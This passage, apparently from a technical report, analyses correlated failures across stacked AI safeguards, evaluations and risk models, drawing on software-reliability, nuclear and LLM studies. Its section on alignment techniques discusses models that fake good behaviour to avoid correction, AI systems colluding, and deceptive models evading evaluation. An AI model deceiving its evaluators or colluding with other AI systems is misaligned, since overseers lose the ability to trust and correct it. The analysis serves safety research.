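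Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to layers built by different methods, which may find different cases hard. If one tenth of cases is hard only for the first layer and another tenth only for the second, with the same miss probabilities, the joint miss rate is 0.6%. Layers that find different cases hard can therefore have a lower joint miss rate than independent layers.

The model also shows how coincident failure can produce quality correlation. The table covers the two layers with the same hard cases and varies only the mix of cases.

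| Hard cases | Missed by first layer | Missed by second layer, of what reaches it | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8% | 35% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 46% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 16% | 56% | 9.1% |

Now suppose a market has three equally common kinds of customer, one for each row. Every developer has the same raw harmful-output rate and uses these two layers, the first for evaluation and the second as a safeguard. Across systems, E and D have a correlation of 0.98, although no developer is more careful than any other. The covariance rule assigns 65% of the variance of ln F to evaluation and 35% to the safeguards, although both layers are the same in every system and all the variation comes from the customers. In a causal graph, the mix of cases is a common cause of both stage factors, like the developer trait in the aligned case. An analyst can remove this source of correlation by testing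 every system on the same set of cases, but the shares then describe that set and not the cases each product receives in use.

### Independently written programs

Engineers tested the independence assumption on software long before AI systems used layered safeguards. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the versions vote on the output. The method relies on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The versions were written by students at two universities who did not communicate. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus,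 2026) describes this design and repeats the experiment with AI.

The versions were individually very reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports substantially more joint failures than expected. In a passage that Ganssle quotes on his embedded systems blog, Knight and Leveson rejected independence "at the 99% confidence level", but only for the particular problem they had set. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the result, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately.

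One experiment can't show that versions of every program fail together, but showing that they fail independently is even harder. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where software must be extremely reliable. For example, if each of two versions fails on one in 100,000 inputs, independence predicts a joint failure on one in ten billion. Confirming with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this would take about 30 billion inputs without a joint failure. A million inputs without one would be consistent with a rate tens of thousands of times higher than predicted.

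Ron and colleagues used the original specification but replaced the students with five AI coding agents. They combined 23 underlying models with three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million-input test, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

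This ratio of 3.7 understates the problem because one very poor version, with 10,469 failures, inflates the prediction. By a rough calculation from the reported totals, that version accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, about 30 coincidences would be expected if failures were independent. At least 419 of the actual coincidences would remain, about 14 times as many, since the Rust and Pascal versions each produced 419 on their own.

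Using different agents did little to make the versions fail on different cases. Among pairs of versions that both failed at least once, φ was exactly 1 in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents. Most of the failing versions made the same geometry mistake. They checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle through all three points, but sometimes a smaller circle contains them.

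Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider voting useful. They found that majority voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 across all possible groups of three. Voting removed the failures that only one version had, including nearly all of those from the worst version. But if the versions had failed independently, the mean for a group of three would have been about 0.3, and the shared mistake accounts for almost all of the gap between 0.3 and 131. The experiment covers only one specification and one attempt per combination, so its exact counts may not carry over to other programs.

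### Errors shared by language models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers far more problems. The researchers had 12 language models write solutions to 224 programming problems and discarded any solutions that failed three basic tests. They then counted how many further tests each pair of solutions failed together. If two solutions fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, independence predicts F₁F₂/T joint failures. On average, 65.9% of pairs had significantly more than that. Majority votes among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, the votes achieved only 24% of that gain.

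Nogueira and colleagues report even stronger correlation on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Their measure averaged 3.39 on edge cases and 2.04 on ordinary tests. However, the measure equals φ multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so it grows with T even if φ stays the same. They created ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge-case tests per problem, and this difference could explain most of the increase.

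They also found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but two studies of multiple-choice questions found that more accurate models make more similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average across pairs was 42% on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if models chose wrong answers at random.

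On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company. On Helm, the regression predicts that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on 13.5 percentage points more of their shared errors than two models of average accuracy.

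These results are compatible with those of Nogueira and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models got wrong, so a pair could share few errors and still score highly. Nogueira and colleagues record which tests two programs fail, but not whether the wrong outputs match. A safeguard that either catches a harmful output or misses it can be wrong in only one way, so the agreement rate among shared errors would always be 100%, whatever the value of φ.

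Unrelated models can also make the same mistake when a question offers one tempting wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right on over 99% of questions.

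Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for accuracy. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In its simplest form, where answers are only right or wrong and the models have equal error rates, this measure equals φ. Two layers that each miss 10% of cases would both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases if they were independent. With a joint miss rate of 4.6%, they agree in 89.2% of cases, so the measure is (0.892 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.4. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every answer.

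Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so they concluded that question difficulty was not a significant confounder. But that last result averages over models of all accuracy levels, so it doesn't directly test whether more accurate models are still more similar on questions of equal difficulty.

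Training is another possible explanation. The increase was steeper among models that developers had trained to follow instructions, which Goel and colleagues suggest may reflect similar training data. For example, the similarity between Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, two models of about the same size, was 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it. If developers use similar data for the models they release and the models that check them, training could affect the overlap between later stages as well as h.

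Both studies found that shared errors distort evaluation when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues show that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Goel and colleagues found that nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A judge that approves failures it shares with the model under test could make m look lower than it is.

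### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a simpler way to allow for coincident failure when they design backup equipment. Two pumps might each break down for their own reasons, but a flood would disable both. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from such common causes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes it as the conditional probability that a common cause also takes out the other channels. For two identical components that each fail with probability p, engineers use approximately

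P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is one in a thousand and β is 0.1, both layers fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as they would if they failed independently. When p is small, β nearly equals φ. For two layers that each miss 10% of cases, with 4.6% missed by both, φ is 0.4 and β is 0.43.

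The beta-factor and shared-difficulty models can give the same joint miss rate for two layers but very different rates for more. In the beta-factor model, a common cause makes every layer fail, so adding layers barely lowers the joint miss rate once separate failures are rare. In the shared-difficulty example, each further layer still catches about a third of the hard cases.

| Layers, each missing 10% | Independent | Shared difficulty | Beta factor |
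|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.18% | 4.3% |

Measuring layers in pairs therefore can't determine how much protection ten layers would give. Testing three together would start to distinguish the models.

Common causes also limit how much differences in safeguards affect the failure rate. Suppose that evaluation still misses 50% of harmful outputs overall, and that 5% of harmful outputs get past both evaluation and any filter, perhaps because they are in a language that neither handles. If the rest of the filter's misses are independent of evaluation's, a filter that misses 7.5% of all harmful outputs has a d of 0.12, while one that misses 15% has a d of 0.19. The second filter misses twice as many harmful outputs when tested separately, but only 1.6 times as many when deployed after evaluation. Even a filter that caught everything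 else would have a d of 0.1. Separate tests would therefore overstate the variation in D and the safeguards' share of the variance.

### Failure modes of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai apply the same concern to *defence in depth*, the use of several protections so that one can work when another fails. They argue that no single technique is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so safety depends on combining techniques. To see how much the techniques' failures would overlap, they compare seven techniques across seven *failure modes*, conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

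Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one, and the second replaces the human ratings with an AI's. In the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. The other four are:

- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** developers find and change the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
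- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results.

Dung and Mai's judgements are as follows, with a question mark where they consider the answer unclear.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
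|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | – | – | – | ? | – | At risk | At risk |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | – | ? | – |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | At risk | At risk | At risk | – | At risk | – | – |
| AI systems collude | – | At risk | At risk | At risk | – | ? | – |
| Training on a narrow bad behaviour causes broad misbehaviour | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | – | – | – |
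| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | – | – | – |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | – | At risk |

The three techniques that are easy to adopt share five conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is risky and recommend more research on techniques with different weaknesses. They suggest combining debate with representation engineering, which together cover almost every condition in the table except the last.

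The arithmetic supports the view that a less reliable technique can be more valuable if its failures are less correlated with those of the others. If two layers each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation (φ) of 0.4, 4.6% of cases get past both. An independent second layer could miss 46% of cases and leave the same joint miss rate.

But a count of shared conditions doesn't measure correlation. Suppose a condition holds with probability 10%, and two techniques each fail with probability 5% when it doesn't hold. Suppose also that their failures are independent of each other both with and without the condition. If the condition raises each failure probability to 10%, both techniques fail together with probability 0.33%, close to the 0.30% expected if their overall failure rates were independent. If it raises each to 90%, the joint probability is 8.3%, compared with 1.8% under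 independence. The table looks the same in both cases because it doesn't record how likely a condition is or how much it weakens each technique.

Some of the entries are also uncertain. Dung and Mai list iterated amplification in their table as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory and ask for empirical work. Measurements of other protections show that overlap varies. Yang found that some pairs of stacked checks gave about as much protection as two independent layers, while others gave only as much as 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers.

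Dung and Mai also set aside safety evaluations and concentrate on training and design techniques. The overlap they describe therefore mostly affects h, because two training techniques with the same weakness lower the raw harmful-output rate less than their separate results suggest. The overlap could extend to evaluation if a model that behaves well in training only to avoid correction does the same during testing, which would raise h and m together. An estimate of m based on an evaluation's success with openly harmful models would then be too low for a deceptive one.

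## Correlated uncertainty in quantitative risk models

An analyst estimating how dangerous one unreleased system will be has no other systems to compare it with. The variance is then the spread of the analyst's own estimates, which are correlated across stages because they share sources of uncertainty.

### Drawing samples from a chain of estimates

Risk analysts usually split a possible harm into a chain of events and estimate each link. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply three terms: how often something sets off the chain, the probability that the whole chain then occurs, and the harm that results. Experts give each number as a most likely value with a range, and the analyst fits a probability distribution to each estimate. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer then draws one value from each distribution, multiplies them,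 and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results represents the analyst's uncertainty about the risk.

The running example works the same way if its standard deviations describe an analyst's uncertainty about one system. One draw might give h = 4%, m = 0.4 and d = 0.15, so that F is 0.24%. The analyst must decide whether a high draw of h should make a high draw of d more likely. The mean of F is 0.26% with independent draws and 0.38% with the correlation of the aligned case, although the median is 0.1% in both. Murray, Barrett and colleagues warn that simple ways of combining probabilities in *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence.

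### The state-of-knowledge correlation

Nuclear engineers have known about this problem since at least 1981, when Apostolakis and Kaplan described it. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain how to handle it in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They call it the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) notes that the Commission's guidance has also used the term "epistemic correlation".

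Suppose two filters of the same type each miss an attack with probability p, and their misses are independent for any given p. An attack then gets past both with probability p². The analyst doesn't know p, so the expected joint miss rate is

Mean[p²] = (Mean[p])² + Var(p).

An analyst who draws a separate value of the miss rate p for each filter calculates the mean joint miss rate as (Mean[p])² instead of Mean[p²]. The error is large when p is very uncertain. Suppose p is lognormal (its logarithm is normally distributed), with a median of one in a thousand and a 95th percentile of one in a hundred. The standard deviation of ln p is then ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40, and its variance is 1.96. For a lognormal p, Mean[p²] is e^1.96, or about 7.1, times (Mean[p])². Separate draws therefore give a mean joint miss rate of 7 in a million, when the correct figure is 50 in a million. The correct mean depends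 heavily on the possibility that p is high, which would affect both filters at once.

Drouin and colleagues use Apostolakis and Kaplan's data in an example with two valves, each of which fails to open with a mean probability of 0.15%. Treating the two estimates as independent understates the mean probability of both valves failing by a factor of 2.7, and the variance of that probability by a factor of about 50. The mean matters because regulators usually compare it with a limit.

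The remedy is to draw p once in each round of the simulation and use that value for every component estimated from the same data. A large model contains so many combinations of failures that analysts usually discard those below some frequency, such as one in a billion per year, before the simulation starts. If they calculate the frequencies as though the estimates were independent, they may discard combinations that belong in the model.

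Drouin and colleagues stress that correcting for this correlation doesn't correct for common-cause failures, or vice versa. If the two filters also tended to miss the same attacks, with a correlation between their misses (φ) of 0.1, the mean joint miss rate would rise from 50 to about 310 per million. More data on each component separately would weaken the state-of-knowledge correlation, but the filters would still miss the same attacks.

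Shared evidence also changes what an analyst should attribute the uncertainty to. If both filters have the same unknown p, all the variance comes from p and can't be divided between the filters. Suppose the whole correlation in the aligned case comes from one set of test prompts that affects the training and safeguard estimates equally. The arithmetic is then the same as for a developer trait, so the test prompts account for 60% of the variance of ln F. Better prompts would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than further study of any single stage.

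### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), who include the methodology's developers, applied it to cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to spying by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

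Their most detailed scenario involves criminal groups that use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. They estimate that, without AI, 10 groups would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and $0.8 million of damage per success, for a total of $102 million a year. They get the 6.4% by multiplying probabilities for the steps of an attack, such as a 65% chance of spreading through the victim's network and an 80% chance of encrypting its files. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.

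The models are *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which arrows show which quantities each probability depends on. Arrows run from an AI system's score on a hacking test to the factors that AI might change. The tests are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimated each factor's value if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

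Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. The experts gave estimates and ranges, discussed them, and then gave a second set. The ransomware scenario alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. They also tried this on the ransomware scenario as a check. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

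The table gives the language model's estimates for the ransomware scenario, assuming that attackers have the best AI of October 2025.

| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Probability of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28m | $0.70m | $1.8m |
| Recovery costs per year | $6m | $77m | $1,381m |
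| Total harm per year, including ransoms | $9m | $103m | $1,749m |

The 95th percentile of total harm is about 200 times the 5th. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Attributing the increase in harm

To find out which factors account for the extra harm from AI, Murray and colleagues apply Shapley's rule to the logarithm of total harm. Because the factors multiply, the order in which they change makes no difference, and the contribution of each is simply

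ln(mean of the factor with AI / mean of the factor without AI).

They then divide each contribution by the sum of the absolute values. Suppose AI makes the number of attackers four times as large, doubles the probability of success, halves the damage per success and leaves the number of attempts unchanged. The contributions are 50%, 25%, −25% and 0%, which add up to 100% only if we ignore the minus sign.

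No single factor contributed most in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker never contributed most in any of them. In two scenarios, estimated total harm was lower when attackers had the AI of October 2025. This seems to be partly because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowers the mean of a skewed distribution even if its most likely value stays the same. A negative contribution may therefore reflect greater confidence in an estimate rather than a belief that AI hinders attackers.

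This attribution divides a change in the mean rather than a variance, but it still depends on independence because correlation between the factors changes the mean of their product. Suppose the factors are lognormal and uncorrelated without AI, but with AI the pairwise covariances between their logarithms add up to 0.4. Mean harm with AI would then be 49% higher than the product of the factor means, and the attribution wouldn't assign this increase to any factor.

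### Attributing the uncertainty

To analyze uncertainty, Murray and colleagues used *Borgonovo's delta*, which measures how much, on average, knowing one factor changes the whole distribution of total harm. Unlike Sobol' indices, it doesn't depend on the choice of scale. They found that knowing any one factor was not enough to explain the distribution of total harm, and concluded that all four factors contribute similarly.

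That conclusion needs more support, because it is possible for no single factor to be sufficient even when the four contribute unequally. If we treat each factor in the table as lognormal, the ranges imply variances of the logarithm of about 0.70 for attackers, 0.41 for attempts, 1.16 for the probability of success and 0.33 for recovery cost. The probability of success would then account for about 45% of the variance in the logarithm of yearly recovery costs, and recovery cost per success for about 13%. This is a rough calculation for one scenario, and a variance share is a different measure from delta.

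In the same figures, the four variances add up to 2.60, while the range for yearly recovery costs implies a variance of 2.71. The simulation's covariances therefore seem to add very little.

Murray and colleagues deliberately build some correlation into their simulation. In each round, they choose one expert at random and draw every factor from that expert's distributions. Suppose one expert is sure there are 10 attackers with a 2% chance of success, and another is sure there are 40 with an 8% chance. At 200 attempts per attacker each year, the first expects 40 successful attacks a year and the second 640, for an average of 340. Choosing an expert separately for each factor would give an average of only 250. When both factors come from the same expert, learning the number of attackers also reveals the probability of success. Delta would therefore count the same disagreement between the experts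 in full for both factors.

### Dependence missing from the model

Once the simulation has chosen an expert and a test score, it draws the factors independently. But an expert may be unsure how well a high test score carries over to attacks on real companies, and that doubt would affect most of the factors at once. In the lognormal approximation above, a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of factors would roughly double mean yearly recovery costs compared with independence.

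Shared errors matter less for the steps of an attack, because the steps' probabilities are fairly high and can't exceed 1. The ranges for three of the steps run from below 20% to above 90%. If we treat each probability as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the mean chance of completing all three steps is 12.5% with independent draws and 25% if all three share one unknown probability. Assuming independence is therefore off by a factor of two, compared with a factor of seven for the two filters, whose miss rates are small and uncertain by factors of ten.

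The choice of estimator is another source of shared error. Estimates from one language model playing five roles may be similar and still all be wrong in the same direction. If the model's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each half the true value, the estimated total harm would be an eighth of the true value. The human experts predicted much larger increases in harm than the language model did, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten.

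The model also simplifies how the steps depend on each other. An attack needs every step to succeed, and Murray and colleagues argue that experts therefore need to estimate each step's probability only on the condition that the previous step succeeded. This is correct if the condition is that all earlier steps succeeded, but it can be wrong if the condition covers only the step immediately before. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, and the first and third steps of an attack each succeed 90% of the time against these companies and 10% of the time against the others. The second step succeeds half the time everywhere, regardless of a company's defences. Each step's estimate is then 50%, which gives a 12.5% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The true probability is 20.5%. Murray and colleagues note that the test scores help to capture dependence between steps, but the scores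 measure the AI system and would not show which companies have weak defences.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) suggests using copulas to model dependence between uncertain quantities. A copula specifies how quantities vary together without changing the distribution of each one. An analyst could therefore keep the experts' ranges and try several strengths of correlation, but would need some other basis for deciding which strength is right.

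The model leaves out safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use everything the AI system is capable of, because people still regularly get round its protections. Safeguards therefore contribute nothing to the model's uncertainty, however important they are in reality. The researchers propose adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gains full access. This factor should multiply only the extra harm from AI, because attackers who don't gain access would carry on without it. If harm is $100 million without AI and $300 million with it, and half of all attackers gain access, the total would be roughly $200 million, not the $150 million that results from multiplying all the harm by the factor. The factor would probably also be correlated with the test score, because developers tend to put stricter safeguards around more capable models.

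### Importance and uncertainty importance

Nuclear engineers measure a component's importance to the risk separately from its importance to the uncertainty. Two of the measures for risk are *Fussell–Vesely importance* and *Birnbaum importance*. Fussell–Vesely importance is the fraction of the risk that involves the component's failure, which is roughly the fraction by which the risk would fall if the component never failed. Birnbaum importance is the risk if the component has failed minus the risk if it works.

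For F = h × m × d, Fussell–Vesely importance is 100% for every stage, because a perfect stage would prevent all the harm. Birnbaum importance differs between stages, and at the medians of the running example it is 1% for the safeguards and 0.2% for evaluation. A stage's Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on how often that stage fails, so it can be high for a filter that almost never misses anything.

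Neither measure shows which estimate the analyst should improve. In the example of two filters with the same unknown p, suppose criminals can also do harm with a stolen, unfiltered copy of the model, at an expected rate of 20 in a million. Attacks past both filters add 50 in a million, so a perfect filter would remove 72% of the expected harm. An analyst who ignored the state-of-knowledge correlation would put this at 26%. Now suppose thorough testing shows that p is exactly 0.71%. The joint miss rate is still 50 in a million and the filter's Fussell–Vesely importance is still 72%, but all the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate for stolen copies. Researchers should therefore study theft, although improving a filter might still be a good way to reduce harm.

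## What crossed experiments on AI systems have measured

In records of released systems, any correlations between the stages come from the developers' choices. An experimenter can break these correlations by choosing which combinations to test. A *crossed design* tests every level of one factor with every level of the others, such as every model behind every filter.

The four invented systems used earlier to introduce covariance show why this works. Two had a T of −1 and two had a T of +1, and their values of D were −1, 0, 0 and +1. The covariance raised the variance of ln F from 1.5 to 2.5. If an experimenter instead puts both kinds of model behind each of the four sets of safeguards, every value of D occurs equally often with T = −1 and T = +1, so the products of T and D cancel and their covariance is zero. The variance of ln F across the eight systems is then 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. Training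 accounts for 67% of it and the safeguards for 33%, whichever the analyst learns first.

These shares are causal because the experimenter chose which safeguards each model got, regardless of developer traits or test results. But they describe a population in which all combinations are equally common. An experiment that crossed the models and safeguards of the aligned case would reproduce the independent case, with a variance of 1.89, while the variance in the actual market is 2.69. Models and filters can still fail on the same inputs in a crossed experiment. If a filter does so with some models but not others, the analysis will show an interaction between model and filter.

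### Six models, four set-ups and four benchmarks

Developers often wrap a model in a *scaffold*, software that decides what the model sees, which tools it can use and how it arrives at an answer. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models from six developers, each on its own and in three scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
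- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and then combines the answers.

Every combination was tested on the same 2,617 questions from four *benchmarks*, or standard test sets. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. XSTest/OR-Bench checks whether a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. The last benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's opinions whatever they are.

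The design called for 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696, mostly sycophancy answers that came from a different Gemini model than the one under test. Each of the remaining 60,112 answers counted as safe (1) or unsafe (0). The variance of these scores divides as follows, where × marks an interaction.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
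| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

### Why the residual is so large

The residual is large because each score can only be 0 or 1. About 73.7% of all answers were safe, so the scores have a variance of 0.737 × 0.263 = 0.194. If a model in a given scaffold answers 80% of a benchmark's questions safely, its individual scores still have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is 83% of the total. The residual is the average of this leftover variance. It comes from chance and from differences between questions within a benchmark, plus a three-way interaction of model, scaffold and benchmark that accounts for about 0.8 percentage points.

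Attribution to stages concerns differences in failure rates, not in single answers. If we leave out the residual but keep the three-way interaction, about 23% of the variance remains. This is the variance between the safety rates of the combinations of benchmark, model and scaffold, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The benchmark accounts for roughly 65% of this remaining variance, the model for 6% and the scaffold for 2%.

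The benchmark's share is so large mainly because the models gave non-sycophantic answers only 34% of the time without a scaffold, but safe answers on BBQ 91% of the time. "Safe" means something different on each benchmark, so this gap doesn't show that one system is better than another. To compare the effects of models and scaffolds, it makes more sense to hold the benchmark fixed, which we can do approximately by dropping the benchmark's main effect and adding each remaining effect to its own interaction with the benchmark. The model then accounts for 51% of the variance in safety rates within a benchmark, the scaffold for 29%, and the interaction between them for 19%. The scaffold's share in the same experiment is therefore either 0.5% or 29%, depending on what the analyst counts as the total.

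All of these shares measure differences in percentage points. On the logarithmic scale, combinations with low failure rates would matter more. For example, map-reduce raised DeepSeek V3.2's rate of biased answers to ambiguous BBQ questions by 26 points, from 2.7% to 28.9%, which is more than a tenfold increase. On TruthfulQA, map-reduce raised the average failure rate by 19 points, from 16.5% to 35.8%, which is only slightly more than double.

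### The missing 1.4%

The shares in the table add up to 98.6% rather than 100% because Gemini 3 Pro has no valid answers on the sycophancy benchmark, which makes the model and benchmark factors slightly correlated. Models did worst on that benchmark, so Gemini's overall safety rate of 89% partly reflects an easier set of questions.

Gringras used *Type II sums of squares*, which credit each main effect only with the variance it explains beyond the other main effects. Variance that the model and the benchmark both explain is therefore credited to neither, just as the total indices in the aligned case leave out what training and safeguards share. A rough calculation from the models' overall safety rates suggests that the model explains 3.0% of the variance when considered before the benchmark and 1.5% when considered after it. This overlap of 1.5 percentage points is about the same as the missing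 1.4%.

### A small average and large effects

The scaffold's 0.5% share of the variance reflects only its average effect over all models and benchmarks. Safety rates averaged 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with multi-agent and 68.6% with map-reduce. Even the 7.3-point drop for map-reduce is small next to the 44-point standard deviation of a single yes-or-no score.

Some combinations of model and scaffold showed much larger effects than these averages. DeepSeek V3.2's score on TruthfulQA rose by 9.7 points in the multi-agent scaffold and fell by 37.8 in map-reduce, a range of 47.5 points. Effects in opposite directions also cancel in the averages. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, but changed the average over all models by only 0.4.

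Some of the map-reduce effect comes from how the benchmarks measure safety. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them usually left the sub-questions without answer options. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions and found that four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. In a separate test of five models, open-ended versions of the safety questions produced scores 5 to 20 points higher than multiple-choice versions. The two versions were also scored differently, so the gap may not come from the models' behaviour. An analyst could easily mistake this kind of test effect for an effect of the deployment set-up.

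The scoring method can change the findings even when the answers are the same. If Gringras had detected refusals by searching for keywords instead of using a language model as a judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the testing code and was also one of the models tested, which is a conflict of interest. Without Opus, the average effect of map-reduce shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points but remains clear.

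### Generalizability theory

A model that scores well on these four benchmarks might not do so on four others. *Generalizability theory* treats the conditions of a measurement as a sample from a wider set of possible conditions, and estimates how well the results would carry over to the rest of that set. Here the models are the objects of measurement, and the scaffolds and benchmarks are the conditions. For an average over s scaffolds and b benchmarks, the reliability coefficient is

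G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold) / s + V(model × benchmark) / b + V(rest) / (s × b)].

V(model) is the variance of the models' true averages over all the scaffolds and benchmarks in the wider set. The benchmark's main effect doesn't appear in the formula, because a hard benchmark that lowers every score equally leaves the differences between models unchanged. The interaction between model and benchmark, meaning that different models do well on different benchmarks, makes a comparison unreliable.

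Gringras estimates G at 0.25, using the five models with complete data. At that value, if one model averages 8 points higher than another, the expected difference over the wider set is only 2 points. By a rough calculation from the reported figures, the standard deviation of the models' true averages is about 2.6 points, while that of the benchmark-specific part of a model's score is 8 or 9 points. Testing on more benchmarks would average out some of the benchmark-specific variation, and G would rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds.

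Five models are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88. The estimate also changes to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, to 0.37 when a different method includes Gemini, and to 0 with the excluded answers put back. Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. The interval supports that conclusion but doesn't show that such scores are worthless.

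### Variance from judges and auditors

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers often have another language model judge them. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, use generalizability theory to measure how much this adds to the variance of a model's benchmark score. Suppose the model answers n questions m times each, and K judges from a panel of P score every answer. The variance of its average score is

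V(question) / n + V(answer) / (n × m) + V(rest) / (n × m × K) + V(judge) / K × (P − K) / (P − 1).

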